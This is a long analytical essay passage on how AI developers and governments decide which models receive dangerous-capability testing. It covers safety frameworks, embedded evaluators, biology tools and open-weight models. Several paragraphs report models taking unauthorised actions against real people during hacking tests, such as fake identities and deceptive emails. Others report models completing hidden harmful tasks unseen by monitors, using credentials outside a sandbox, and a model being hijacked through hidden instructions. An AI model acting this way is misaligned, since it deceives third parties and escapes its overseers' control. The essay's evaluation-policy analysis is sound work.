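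Intensive testing can itself do harm. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during hacking evaluations in July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The models created fake identities on the software site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and turned off important safeguards. It is now building network controls and real-time monitoring, which make each intensive test more expensive and give another reason to run fewer of them.

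AISI can also lose access to the models it most wants to test. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Conner lists as an open question whether the secret US framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the US restriction could reduce testing by AISI, the better-funded institute.

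### Evaluators inside the companies

Independent evaluators have even less capacity. METR had about 30 staff in the spring, so it can't screen every new model. It has to pick a few important questions and work with developers that will give it enough access to answer them.

Two developers now let independent evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

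Evaluators embedded in a company have more say over what they examine than testers who receive a finished model a few days before launch and can test only that one. An embedded evaluator may learn about a more worrying model that the company never plans to sell. How far they can investigate it depends on their agreement with the company, which could define the scope to exclude its most sensitive work.

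The arrangements also concentrate scarce testers at two companies. Six people are about a fifth of the staff METR had in the spring, and METR is also one of OpenAI's four assessors. This makes sense if the greatest dangers are inside those companies, but it leaves fewer people to test other developers' models.

In September, the leaders of companies including Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to commission independent assessments and set up board committees to receive the reports. The government calls the accord "morally binding" but, according to ABC News, has not said how it will monitor compliance.

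### Developers with little outside testing

SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) stated in May that every major American frontier developer now took part in voluntary government evaluations. But the five companies with agreements did not include Meta or Nvidia, which the Center for American Progress counts among frontier developers. Meta did arrange its own outside test, using the company Irregular for a hacking evaluation in which its Muse Spark 1.1 model broke into another company's systems.

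Smaller developers of closed models are worse off. Axios reports that the federal framework will probably leave out many companies with less advanced systems, and those that weren't invited to the August briefing don't know what the framework contains. This matters most for a small company whose model is unusually good at one dangerous task, because the company would have to recognise the danger itself and then find a tester.

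The most serious gap is among developers of strong open-weight models, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The federal framework excludes these models. Government institutes can download and test them after release, but by then nobody can recall them. Nolan reports that even companies that want to cooperate are unsure whether they can submit an open-weight model for review. Officials could at least let them do so before they publish the weights.

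## How developers decide which of their models get full testing

Outside testers mostly examine models that a developer has already tested, so the developer makes the first and largest decision about how intensively to test a model. Most large developers explain their approach in a safety framework and report test results in system cards, which they publish alongside new models. In the frameworks, developers commit to testing their most advanced models but define less firmly which models those are, so the system cards often show more clearly how developers apply the frameworks.

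### Anthropic's rule

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, sets four safeguard thresholds. A model reaches one of them if it can:

- significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons
- stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new ones
- plausibly carry out serious sabotage inside an organisation that relies on it heavily
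- do the work of large research teams, or speed it up dramatically

Anthropic tests its models for hacking too, but hacking isn't one of the four.

Anthropic must publish a new risk analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all its public models and some internal ones. The report must include test results for each model, though Anthropic can analyse similar models as a group. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether the assessment is good enough.

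The policy gives no score or margin for "significantly", and it doesn't specify which tests a model must take. Anthropic thinks it can't yet describe in much detail which evaluations would show that a model has crossed a threshold. Even if that's true, an outsider can't tell from the policy whether a given model should be tested by a panel of biologists or only with automated questions.

Earlier versions of the policy were more exact. From October 2024, it required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements from later training. If each year frontier compute grows fivefold and efficiency improves three- to tenfold, effective compute quadruples every four to six months, so the two triggers would have come at about the same time. The first version, from 2023, had a three-month limit and required a safety buffer so that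 tests would give warning before a model had six times as much effective compute.

Anthropic had trouble keeping to these rules. In its history of the policy (2026), it admitted finishing one round of evaluations three days late and omitting some basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. It had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, because nobody could predict the buffer with confidence. Anthropic extended the limit to six months because the shorter one had led its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. It completely rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the current version has no compute trigger.

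### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks OpenAI's existing safeguards don't address. That includes every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, important internal agents that substantially advance the frontier, and smaller or updated models that turn out to be unexpectedly strong. The framework addresses risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

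OpenAI starts with automated tests that it can run often. If these suggest that a model may have crossed a threshold, an internal safety group can ask for what OpenAI calls deep dives, such as red teaming by experts or laboratory studies. The group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. An early version of the framework also required tests whenever effective compute doubled, but OpenAI dropped that rule in 2025.

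*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 post, criticizes the framework for containing almost nothing about the evaluations themselves, so readers have to look for them in the system cards. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework after the Hugging Face breach.

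Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has a similar starting point. The company regularly runs "early warning" tests on its most powerful models, and on others that might represent an exceptional jump in capability. For each test, it sets an alert level below the dangerous level, so that a model won't pass from one to the other before the next round of tests. Internal councils review the response when a model reaches an alert level. In 2024, Google DeepMind had aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute or three months of fine-tuning, so all three companies have moved from fixed numerical triggers towards judgement.

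Developers had a reason to drop the fixed rule, since nobody can measure effective compute precisely. But a company could have kept it as a minimum, testing after a fourfold increase at the latest and earlier if its experts were concerned. The change also reduces developers' legal risk. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, and it is much easier to prove that a company missed a six-month deadline than that it misjudged what counts as "significantly".

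### Microsoft and NVIDIA

Two companies have set out more explicit ways of deciding how much testing a model gets. Microsoft's 2025 framework starts with benchmarks of general abilities, such as scientific reasoning, software engineering and tool use. The company runs these during pretraining, after pretraining and before deployment, then at least every six months. A model that shows frontier-level ability then gets deeper tests of its abilities in weapons, hacking and autonomy. This approach is close to Vanschoren's two tiers, and it could also miss a model with one unusually dangerous skill.

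NVIDIA's 2025 framework puts each model in one of five risk categories based on its capabilities, intended use and autonomy. Models in higher categories get a fuller assessment and need more senior approval, up to an independent committee. Because the framework considers intended use, NVIDIA can give a less capable model more scrutiny if it will be used in a sensitive setting. Intended use is a less helpful criterion for a model with published weights, because the people who download the model decide how to use it.

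| Developer | What the company considers | What follows | Who decides | What gets less testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Capability compared with models already analysed | New public risk analysis | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Models that aren't significantly more capable |
| OpenAI | Plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards don't cover | Automated tests, then deep dives if needed | Leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Minor updates and smaller models without unexpected gains |
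| Google DeepMind | Whether a model is among its most powerful or an exceptional jump | Early-warning tests | Internal councils | Other models |
| Microsoft | General benchmark scores | Deeper tests for three dangers | Executives responsible for AI governance | Models without frontier-level scores |
| NVIDIA | Capabilities, intended use and autonomy | Fuller assessment as the category rises | Increasingly senior staff, then a committee | Models in the lowest categories |

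### Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5

Anthropic released three models of different sizes within about a month in September and October 2026. Opus 5.5 is the largest, Sonnet 5.5 is faster and cheaper, and Haiku 5.5 is a small model for high-volume work such as summarising. The summaries on Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) show how their testing differed. The hacking scores in the table come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026).

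| | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on Anthropic's capability index | 169.12 | 167.93 | Well below Opus 5.5 |
| Multi-stage hacking challenges completed | 67.6% | 46.1% | 3.3% |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Treated as able to help | Treated as able to help, with three automated tests reported | Treated as able to help, with four automated tests reported |
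| New chemical and biological weapons | Below the threshold after expert red teaming | Below the threshold because Opus 5.5 is | Below the threshold because stronger models are |
| Automating AI research | Internal engineering test and outside testing by METR | Inferred from Opus 5.5 | Inferred from Opus 5.5 |
| Carrying out a hidden harmful task | Tested | Tested | Tested |

Anthropic says it tested Haiku less intensively because the model is not at the frontier. For chemical and biological weapons, it used only automated tests and skipped those with human experts and participants.

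Those skipped tests can matter a good deal. Experts who red-teamed Opus 5.5 found that it struggled to produce genuinely new ideas, sometimes misrepresented papers because it had relied on their abstracts, and made scientific mistakes that users without expertise in the area missed. An automated question set would probably not have shown all of this. But these weaknesses kept the model below the threshold, so skipping such tests on a smaller model is less risky than it sounds, as long as the company doesn't assume that the smaller model has the same weaknesses.

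The decision looks reasonable for Haiku. The model is far behind on the general index and on hacking, and Anthropic still treated it as able to help with known weapons and applied automated filters to match. However, Haiku did better than both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on one part of a biology test, predicting the properties of RNA sequences, and its general score alone would not have revealed this. Anthropic did not consider the result alarming because Haiku struggled to use the predictions to design new sequences.

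Whether Sonnet needs full testing is less clear. It scored only 1.19 points below Opus 5.5 on the index and about the same on the three automated weapons tests. Yet it has narrower biology safeguards than Opus 5.5, because Anthropic estimates that it is much less able than Opus 5.5 to help develop new weapons, and no more able than Opus 5. Since that estimate supports decisions about both safeguards and testing, it would be worth having an expert spend a few days checking it.

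Anthropic tested whether each of the smaller models could carry out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing, rather than inferring their behavior from their capabilities. When the monitor couldn't see the models' reasoning, Haiku succeeded 6% of the time on one test and Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time, partly because Haiku often declined to try. On another test, which used a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computer environment), the smaller model did worse. Sonnet 5.5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 5.1% of scenarios and Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

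OpenAI has used a similar shortcut for two settings of one model. Its *GPT‑5.5 System Card* (2026) generally treats results for GPT-5.5 as a good guide to GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model with more computation spent in parallel on each answer. OpenAI tested Pro separately where it thought the extra computation could change the risk or the protections needed. This approach is sensible, but it relies on OpenAI judging correctly where the extra computation matters.

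### One model, two products

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, share one underlying model, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did. Fable is available to everyone, and its filters block high-risk hacking tasks and most biology research. Mythos has looser filters. Organisations must apply to use it, but large customers can also use it through a security product that scans their code.

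A test of raw capability therefore needs to be run only once. For the previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran the tests required by its policy on Mythos, the version without the extra filters, because those tests were meant to measure what the underlying model could do. Tests that don't set off the filters, such as those for honesty, can use either version. Outside testers, including AISI and METR, examined the model underlying Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release.

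Their results apply to both products but can't show whether Fable's filters work, so testers have to check the filters on Fable itself. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing and that Anthropic considers the new safeguards just as robust. The drop alone can't confirm that, because the filter would block fewer requests if it made fewer mistakes about harmless ones or if it let more dangerous ones through. To tell the difference, testers need to attack both versions of the filter with the same dangerous requests.

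Fable also uses more than one model. When a filter blocks a hacking request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests. So the evidence that Fable 5.2 is safe in these two fields comes partly from tests that Anthropic ran on other models months earlier; its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 dates from May. It would make sense to test the whole arrangement, including whether a user can combine the weaker model's answers with help that Fable still gives.

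Some product tests produce little information because the model does so well without extra safeguards. In one test, an automated attacker used hidden instructions to try to hijack Fable 5.1 while the model was operating a computer. The attacker succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts, and the rate was the same with Anthropic's extra safeguards on. With so few successes, the test couldn't show whether the safeguards helped.

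Mythos relies on access control for some of the protection that Fable gets from filters. A full test of the product would therefore include the application process, for example by checking whether a made-up company could get access. That requires investigators rather than machine-learning engineers, and it is easy to overlook if a company thinks of evaluation only as testing models.

### Inferring a result from an earlier model

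Most of these shortcuts rely on a simple inference. If a developer tests model A thoroughly and finds that it is below a threshold, then any model no more capable than A is also below it.

A developer can apply model A's result to model B if that result is still right and B is no stronger at the dangerous task in question. The developer's doubts about these two claims add up. If it is 95% sure that A is below the threshold and 95% sure that B is no stronger, it can be at least 90% sure that B is below the threshold. If it then clears model C because it is 95% sure that C is no stronger than B, the minimum falls to 85%. Developers should therefore compare each new model directly with one that experts have tested, rather than with one that inherited its result.

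The inference works in only one direction, because if A has crossed a threshold, a weaker B may or may not have crossed it. Anthropic deals with this by treating Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5 as able to help with known weapons, even though it finds it hard to say with full confidence that any model has reached that threshold. This approach is cautious and reduces testing, but it blocks some harmless requests.

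An old result can go out of date within weeks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, dated 24 July, argued that the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which Anthropic had rated as posing a "very low" risk of harmful behaviour that nobody intended. The following month Anthropic raised its estimate of that risk from very low to low, because incidents during hacking tests had made the company less certain. This changed part of the argument for Opus 5, even though the model itself was the same. A developer that relies on earlier models' results needs a list of which models depend on which results, so that it can reassess every affected model when a result changes.

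A model can also be weaker than another overall but stronger in a dangerous domain. Zvi points out in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 looked marginally better than Mythos 5 on virology, despite being well behind it at chaining software exploits together. Anthropic had avoided training Opus 5 on hacking tasks, so its weakness there was little evidence of weakness in biology. The company argued that Opus 5 had other limitations, such as wasting effort on checking its own work and doing more than a task required. These may justify lighter biology filters, but the argument is about how the model works on long projects, which the developer would need to test separately from its knowledge of viruses.

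The inference has more support in the case of hacking. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the model as significantly less capable at hacking than Mythos 5, and the company reported four hacking evaluations to support this. It then gave Sonnet 5 safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which are better at hacking than Sonnet 5 but far behind Mythos. This comparison is much stronger than one based on a general index because it was specific to hacking and used new tests. The EU's Code of Practice uses a similar comparison, one risk at a time, to determine whether a model can be excused from outside testing.

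Finally, the inference covers a model's capability but not its safeguards. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are equally capable, so a rule that exempted any model "no more capable than one already tested" would let a developer remove Fable's filters without testing anything. Haiku 5.5 has somewhat lighter hacking safeguards than Anthropic's other recent models. This is probably fine because it succeeded in only 3.3% of multi-stage attacks, but Anthropic had to run the test to get that score. A developer that publishes a model's weights should never rely on a test result from a filtered product.

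### When to test again

Further training is the clearest reason to repeat a test, but developers train their models almost constantly and can't call in experts every time. Small updates can also add up. Zvi estimates in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that a five-point rise on Anthropic's capability index roughly doubles a model's chance of success at a given task. Suppose a developer repeats its tests after a five-point rise, and releases four updates, each two points better than the last. If it compares each update only with the one before, none triggers new tests. But the fourth is eight points above the model that experts examined, which by Zvi's estimate roughly triples its chance of success on a hard task. If the developer compared every update with the last fully tested model, the third would trigger new tests because it is six points higher.

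Anthropic's policy is vulnerable to this problem. Under the policy, Anthropic compares a new model with all models whose risks it has already analysed publicly, including in system cards. If it clears each model by citing the previous model's card, the baseline rises with every release. The regular Risk Reports limit this, since they cover all public models at least every six months, but Anthropic doesn't have to repeat the expert tests for these reports. Six months is also a long time at the current pace of progress. Opus 5 scored 162.1 on the index in July and Opus 5.5 scored 169.12 in September, a rise of seven points in about two months, assuming that Anthropic didn't recalibrate the scale in between.

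Developers also have reason to retest a model when it gets new tools, a larger computing budget, a longer memory or permission to run many copies at once. OpenAI's framework covers significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it or releasing its weights. Microsoft repeats its screen every six months to catch improvements in both training and tools.

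Better elicitation is the easiest reason for retesting to forget, because neither the model nor the product has changed. If testers discover that a model does much better when it can make several attempts and choose the best, all their earlier results may be too low. Retesting everything would be expensive, so a developer could start with the models it uses as references, because an error in their results affects every model whose assessment relies on them.

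Testers sometimes examine a different version of a model from the one released. According to Zvi, METR tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released one. This difference makes the test more conservative, since a less capable model should be no more dangerous. Zvi suspects that Anthropic may have weakened the model on purpose to keep it below a threshold, but offers little evidence beyond the difference itself. The opposite case, in which training continues after the testers have finished, is more worrying. System cards should always state which version each tester had.

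### Models that stay inside the company

Release no longer works well as the deadline for testing, because developers now use their strongest models for months on their own research before releasing them. During that time, a model can escape its test environment, sabotage research or speed up the development of its successors, even though outsiders can't use it to help build a weapon.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed the breach of Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra, which OpenAI was still developing, might meet its highest threshold for hacking. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of frontier reinforcement learning while it improved its safeguards. It also began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, including during training and evaluation, with a system that can trigger a review and interrupt risky activity. OpenAI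 planned to send security recommendations to outside testers, since a dangerous test could go wrong on their computers as easily as on its own.

OpenAI's written duties are narrower than this response. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company meets Californian and EU law, covers models it has deployed externally. The framework covers internal models only in some cases, and only for risks from models getting around human oversight. The *Preparedness Framework* goes further by including important internal agents, but only those that substantially advance the frontier.

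Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has already analysed. At a minimum, its Risk Reports must treat such risks as present in models that do large-scale research with full autonomy. The 30 days start when the company reaches its conclusion, not when employees start using the model, so a slow assessment delays the deadline. A great advance in a model's biology abilities wouldn't by itself trigger the duty while the model stayed inside the company. Excluding biology is defensible if only a few trusted people have access to the model, but less so if thousands of employees do or if the company's security is weak.

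A better trigger for testing would be a model's first use on real work. Before developers let a new model write code for their own systems, they could run a short set of tests for sabotage, escape and hacking, and limit the model's access until they have the results. The model would still need full testing before release, but the short tests would catch the earliest dangers while developers can still change the training.

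### Companies that set their own lines

A developer that writes a framework chooses the threshold, designs the tests, runs most of them and decides whether the model has passed, and it earns more if the model passes. Anthropic launched Haiku 5.5, its third model in a month, ahead of a planned stock-market listing. Nobody has shown that the timing affected the testing, but a company in that position has strong reasons not to find a problem that would take three months to fix.

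*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices found among the 12 would score only 52%. Nearly all the companies failed to state a numerical limit on the risk they would accept, to specify which capabilities would make them pause development, and to look systematically for unknown risks.

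These scores measure documents, and a company with a poor framework could still test carefully, while one with a good framework could ignore it. The criteria also reflect the view that AI developers should follow the practices of industries that have had much longer to learn from accidents. Even so, the 52% is hard to dismiss, because it comes from comparing the companies with one another and shows that each could improve considerably by copying its rivals. The study came out before Anthropic's rewrite and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, so the individual scores are now out of date.

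The rewrite has been controversial. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3 separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi argues that the company broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, is more favourable. It calls the new Risk Reports valuable, though they rely largely on self-reporting, and argues that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company won't keep. Its main concern is that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

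Anthropic has also changed individual thresholds. In May 2026, it narrowed the one for new biological and chemical weapons. Previously, a model reached the threshold if it could significantly help people who might develop such weapons; now it must be able to replace world-leading specialists. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi calls the new threshold strictly harder to cross and objects that the system card presented the change as a clarification. Anthropic calls it a revision in the policy itself. The company said it made the change to track the danger more closely, and a threshold that every good biology assistant crosses would be of little use. But the timing is uncomfortable because Anthropic's models were approaching the old threshold.

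The dispute over AI research is easier to check because the threshold is numerical. Anthropic's threshold is met if AI progress runs at twice its earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. Zvi cites an estimate of 1.88 times, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and notes that 32 of 100 versions of the calculation gave 2 or more. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the threshold. The day after the release, it stated in its stock-market listing filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

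The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, since the policy covers progress that Anthropic either observes or expects. But the distinction matters because a model that crosses this threshold counts as "highly capable" under the policy, and an outside reviewer must then examine the Risk Report if Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. A company that makes its own judgment about the threshold can therefore also decide whether it needs an outside review.

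Anthropic's main reply is that if one developer paused to add protections while the others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its influence. OpenAI's framework similarly lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic says that, ideally, third parties would decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. In the meantime, it has promised a yearly outside check on whether it followed its own procedures, and has given METR's embedded evaluators a close view of its work.

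Competition is a good reason for a company not to promise to stop unless its rivals do too, but a much weaker reason for it to judge its own test results, because an outside judge would not slow down a model that was clearly below the threshold. The companies sometimes decide against their own interests. OpenAI paused a major training run. In February 2026, Anthropic admitted that ruling out one of its thresholds had become more subjective than it would like, so it had decided to write a sabotage risk report for every model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

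One easy improvement would be for developers to publish, before testing, which result would change their decision. Anthropic already does something like this for AI research. It thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score 85% on a test made from real engineering problems, and Opus 5.5 scored 55.8%. It has no such figure for biology. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants in a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria said they could not have finished the task in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2, but Anthropic still judged the model to be below the threshold. Zvi agrees with that conclusion but wants to know what number would have changed it. If Anthropic named the number in advance, outsiders could at least see when Anthropic changed it.

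## Small and specialised models that thresholds miss

The laws and the developers' frameworks concentrate on large general-purpose models. The strongest evidence against this focus comes from specialised biology models, which take little compute to train, and from smaller or open-weight models that catch up with frontier models within months. Developers can often release these models without testing them for dangerous capabilities.

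### Biological design tools

A biological design tool learns mainly from data such as protein and genetic sequences to predict how biological material behaves or to propose new designs. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, mentions a related biology model, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures and interactions of biological molecules. Researchers use such tools to develop medicines and vaccines, but some could also help make a pathogen more dangerous.

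The main rules rarely apply to specialised models. A model that handles only biological sequences usually isn't general-purpose under EU law, and the three US state laws also cover only general-purpose models.

Compute thresholds wouldn't catch many of them either. By the standard formula, training a model with 1 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of sequence data takes about 3 × 10^21 operations, less than a three-thousandth of the EU's 10^25 threshold. At 2024 rental prices, which put a 10^25 run at $7 million, the chips would cost about $2,100, which a university laboratory could easily afford.

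*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes how RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, built an index to find the most worrying AI tools for biology. The researchers defined eight categories, including protein engineering, vaccine design and predicting the properties of pathogens. They searched the literature and asked experts, and found 1,131 tools, of which 367 seemed to have potential frontier capabilities. They chose 57 of these that covered a range of tasks, designs and abilities relevant to misuse, and gave each a combined score for those abilities and for how mature and available it was.

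RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools (23%) red, meaning high concern. Another 15 were amber, which calls for case-by-case follow-up, and the other 29 needed no immediate action. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that eight of the 13 red tools (61.5%) were fully open source. It also cites a separate survey of 375 biological tools, only 3% of which had any safeguards.

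The ratings don't prove that the 13 tools are dangerous, and the researchers recommend urgent testing and red teaming to find out. They picked the 57 for variety from the most advanced tools, so the 23% is a poor guide to the other 1,074. Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index doesn't name the tools it assessed. Publishing the names could help attackers choose a tool, but withholding them prevents outside scientists from checking the ratings.

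The risk from a dangerous tool also depends on whether anyone is willing and able to misuse it. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* argues that warnings of an AI-enabled biological catastrophe rest on limited evidence. Successful attacks are extremely rare, partly because few people have both the motive and the expertise. But Zakaria warns that connecting a design tool to a general-purpose model that can plan and automate the work might make misuse easier.

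In the invented example of 40 models, spreading tests evenly became as good as concentrating them on the frontier once 7.4% of lower-ranked models were dangerous. As a rough comparison, about four of the index's 57 tools, or a third of the red ones, would have to be dangerous to reach that rate. That is possible, but nobody has shown it. Even then, testers would do better to examine the 13 red tools than to spread their time evenly.

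The index also goes out of date quickly, since most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research. RAND is therefore developing an observatory that will use partly automated methods to find and screen new tools, then send the most worrying ones to experts. The observatory will publish summaries but share detailed assessments only with trusted governments. Developers will also get a calculator for estimating a tool's risk from its features and how they plan to release it.

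### A lower compute line for biology

A threshold of 10^23 operations for biology models, like the one in Executive Order 14110, would catch the largest ones but miss the billion-parameter model above, which takes only 3% of that compute. Lowering the threshold to 10^21 would catch that model, but also many harmless ones.

A tool's compute doesn't show whether it designs biological material or classifies it. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an industry briefing, focuses more on tools that contribute to design, engineering or experimental planning than on those used for harmless classification or quality control.

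A trigger based on what a tool does would therefore work better. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) proposes tiers that combine a tool's misuse-relevant capability, its accessibility, and the possible consequences of the biological function it affects. Protein design, for example, is in a moderate tier but becomes a leading concern when the user has access to synthesis, which turns a digital design into physical material.

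A regulator could require the developer of any tool in a listed category to complete a short questionnaire, perhaps based on RAND's calculator, and send the highest-risk tools to expert testers. Developers would have a reason to understate the risk, so the regulator should check a sample of the answers. Expert testing would still be a lot of work, because about 84 of the 367 tools on the shortlist would be red if the 57 tools were typical.

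The test results would also need to affect who can use a tool. *From Turing to Tomorrow* describes an option in which only researchers with relevant expertise would get unrestricted access to the riskiest tools. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has proposed a framework that combines risk levels, tiered access and checks that users are legitimate. Google DeepMind already restricts its AlphaProteo tool to selected researchers.

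So a trigger for biology is workable, but it would leave two gaps. The 57 tools come from 24 countries, so a rule in one country would reach only some developers. A list of dangerous fields would also miss any field that nobody has yet recognised as dangerous.

### From the frontier to a gaming computer

Dangerous abilities spread differently among general-purpose models, because other developers soon match what the leaders can do. Epoch AI finds that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its capabilities index. The gap in scores was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

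The newest figures come from the researcher Sebastian Raschka, who compares each open-weight release with the first public closed model to reach the same score. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports that most of the open-weight models trailed by two to six months. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and Amazon's Ergo was 175.

Public benchmarks may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on those with public questions, but by eight to ten months on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model to questions they can see.

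The lag also seems longer for hacking. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in October the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored about as well on hacking as the leading closed models of six to seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of four to seven months in the summer. Epoch and AISI used different tests, and some of Epoch's scores rest on only a few tests, so this is weak evidence that the gap has widened.

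Some models that can be downloaded need a lot of hardware to run. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Kimi K3 takes up about 1.5 terabytes and that a suggested setup for running it uses at least 64 AI chips. The article covers a September report by Mozilla, which campaigns for open models. On the index Mozilla used, the best open-weight model was three points behind the leading closed model. The best open-weight model that fits on a single server was 10 points behind the leader, and the best that fits on a single chip was 23 points behind.

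In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models running on one gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 matched frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. This appears to be the latest direct measurement of how far models on home computers lag behind the frontier. The real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers often optimise small models for particular benchmarks.

Many of the models that catch up stay below the EU's compute threshold. Epoch's figures allow a direct comparison:

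| Model | Released | Training compute | Capabilities index | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142.0 | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 | No |

Kimi K2.5 came out six months after Grok 4 and scored about as well with roughly an eighty-sixth of the compute. The compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, and the margins of error on the scores overlap, so the exact order means little. But Grok 4 would fall below the EU threshold only if its compute estimate were 50 times too high. This is strong evidence that a fixed compute threshold misses models about as capable as ones it covers, but much weaker evidence against testing the frontier first,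 since OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 153.7 when Kimi K2.5 came out.

### Distillation

Developers can also catch up through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer gives the stronger model, called the teacher, a large set of questions and collects its answers, often including the reasoning. The developer then trains a smaller model, the student, to produce similar answers. Copying the teacher's solutions takes far less compute than the long training run in which the teacher learned to solve the problems.

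DeepSeek has published several models that it distilled from its R1 model. In Epoch's data, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scores 47% on the GPQA-diamond science questions, while a Qwen model of the same size distilled from R1 scores 62%.

Suppose a 32-billion-parameter student learns from 5 billion tokens of a teacher's answers:

**6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^9) ≈ 1 × 10^21 operations**

If Qwen2.5 32B was trained on as much data as the 72-billion-parameter version, its original training took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations. The distillation in this example would add only about 0.03% to that. Generating the answers would add another 3 × 10^20 operations for a teacher with 32 billion active parameters, and EU rules also count these operations if the data isn't public. Neither figure includes the teacher's own training.

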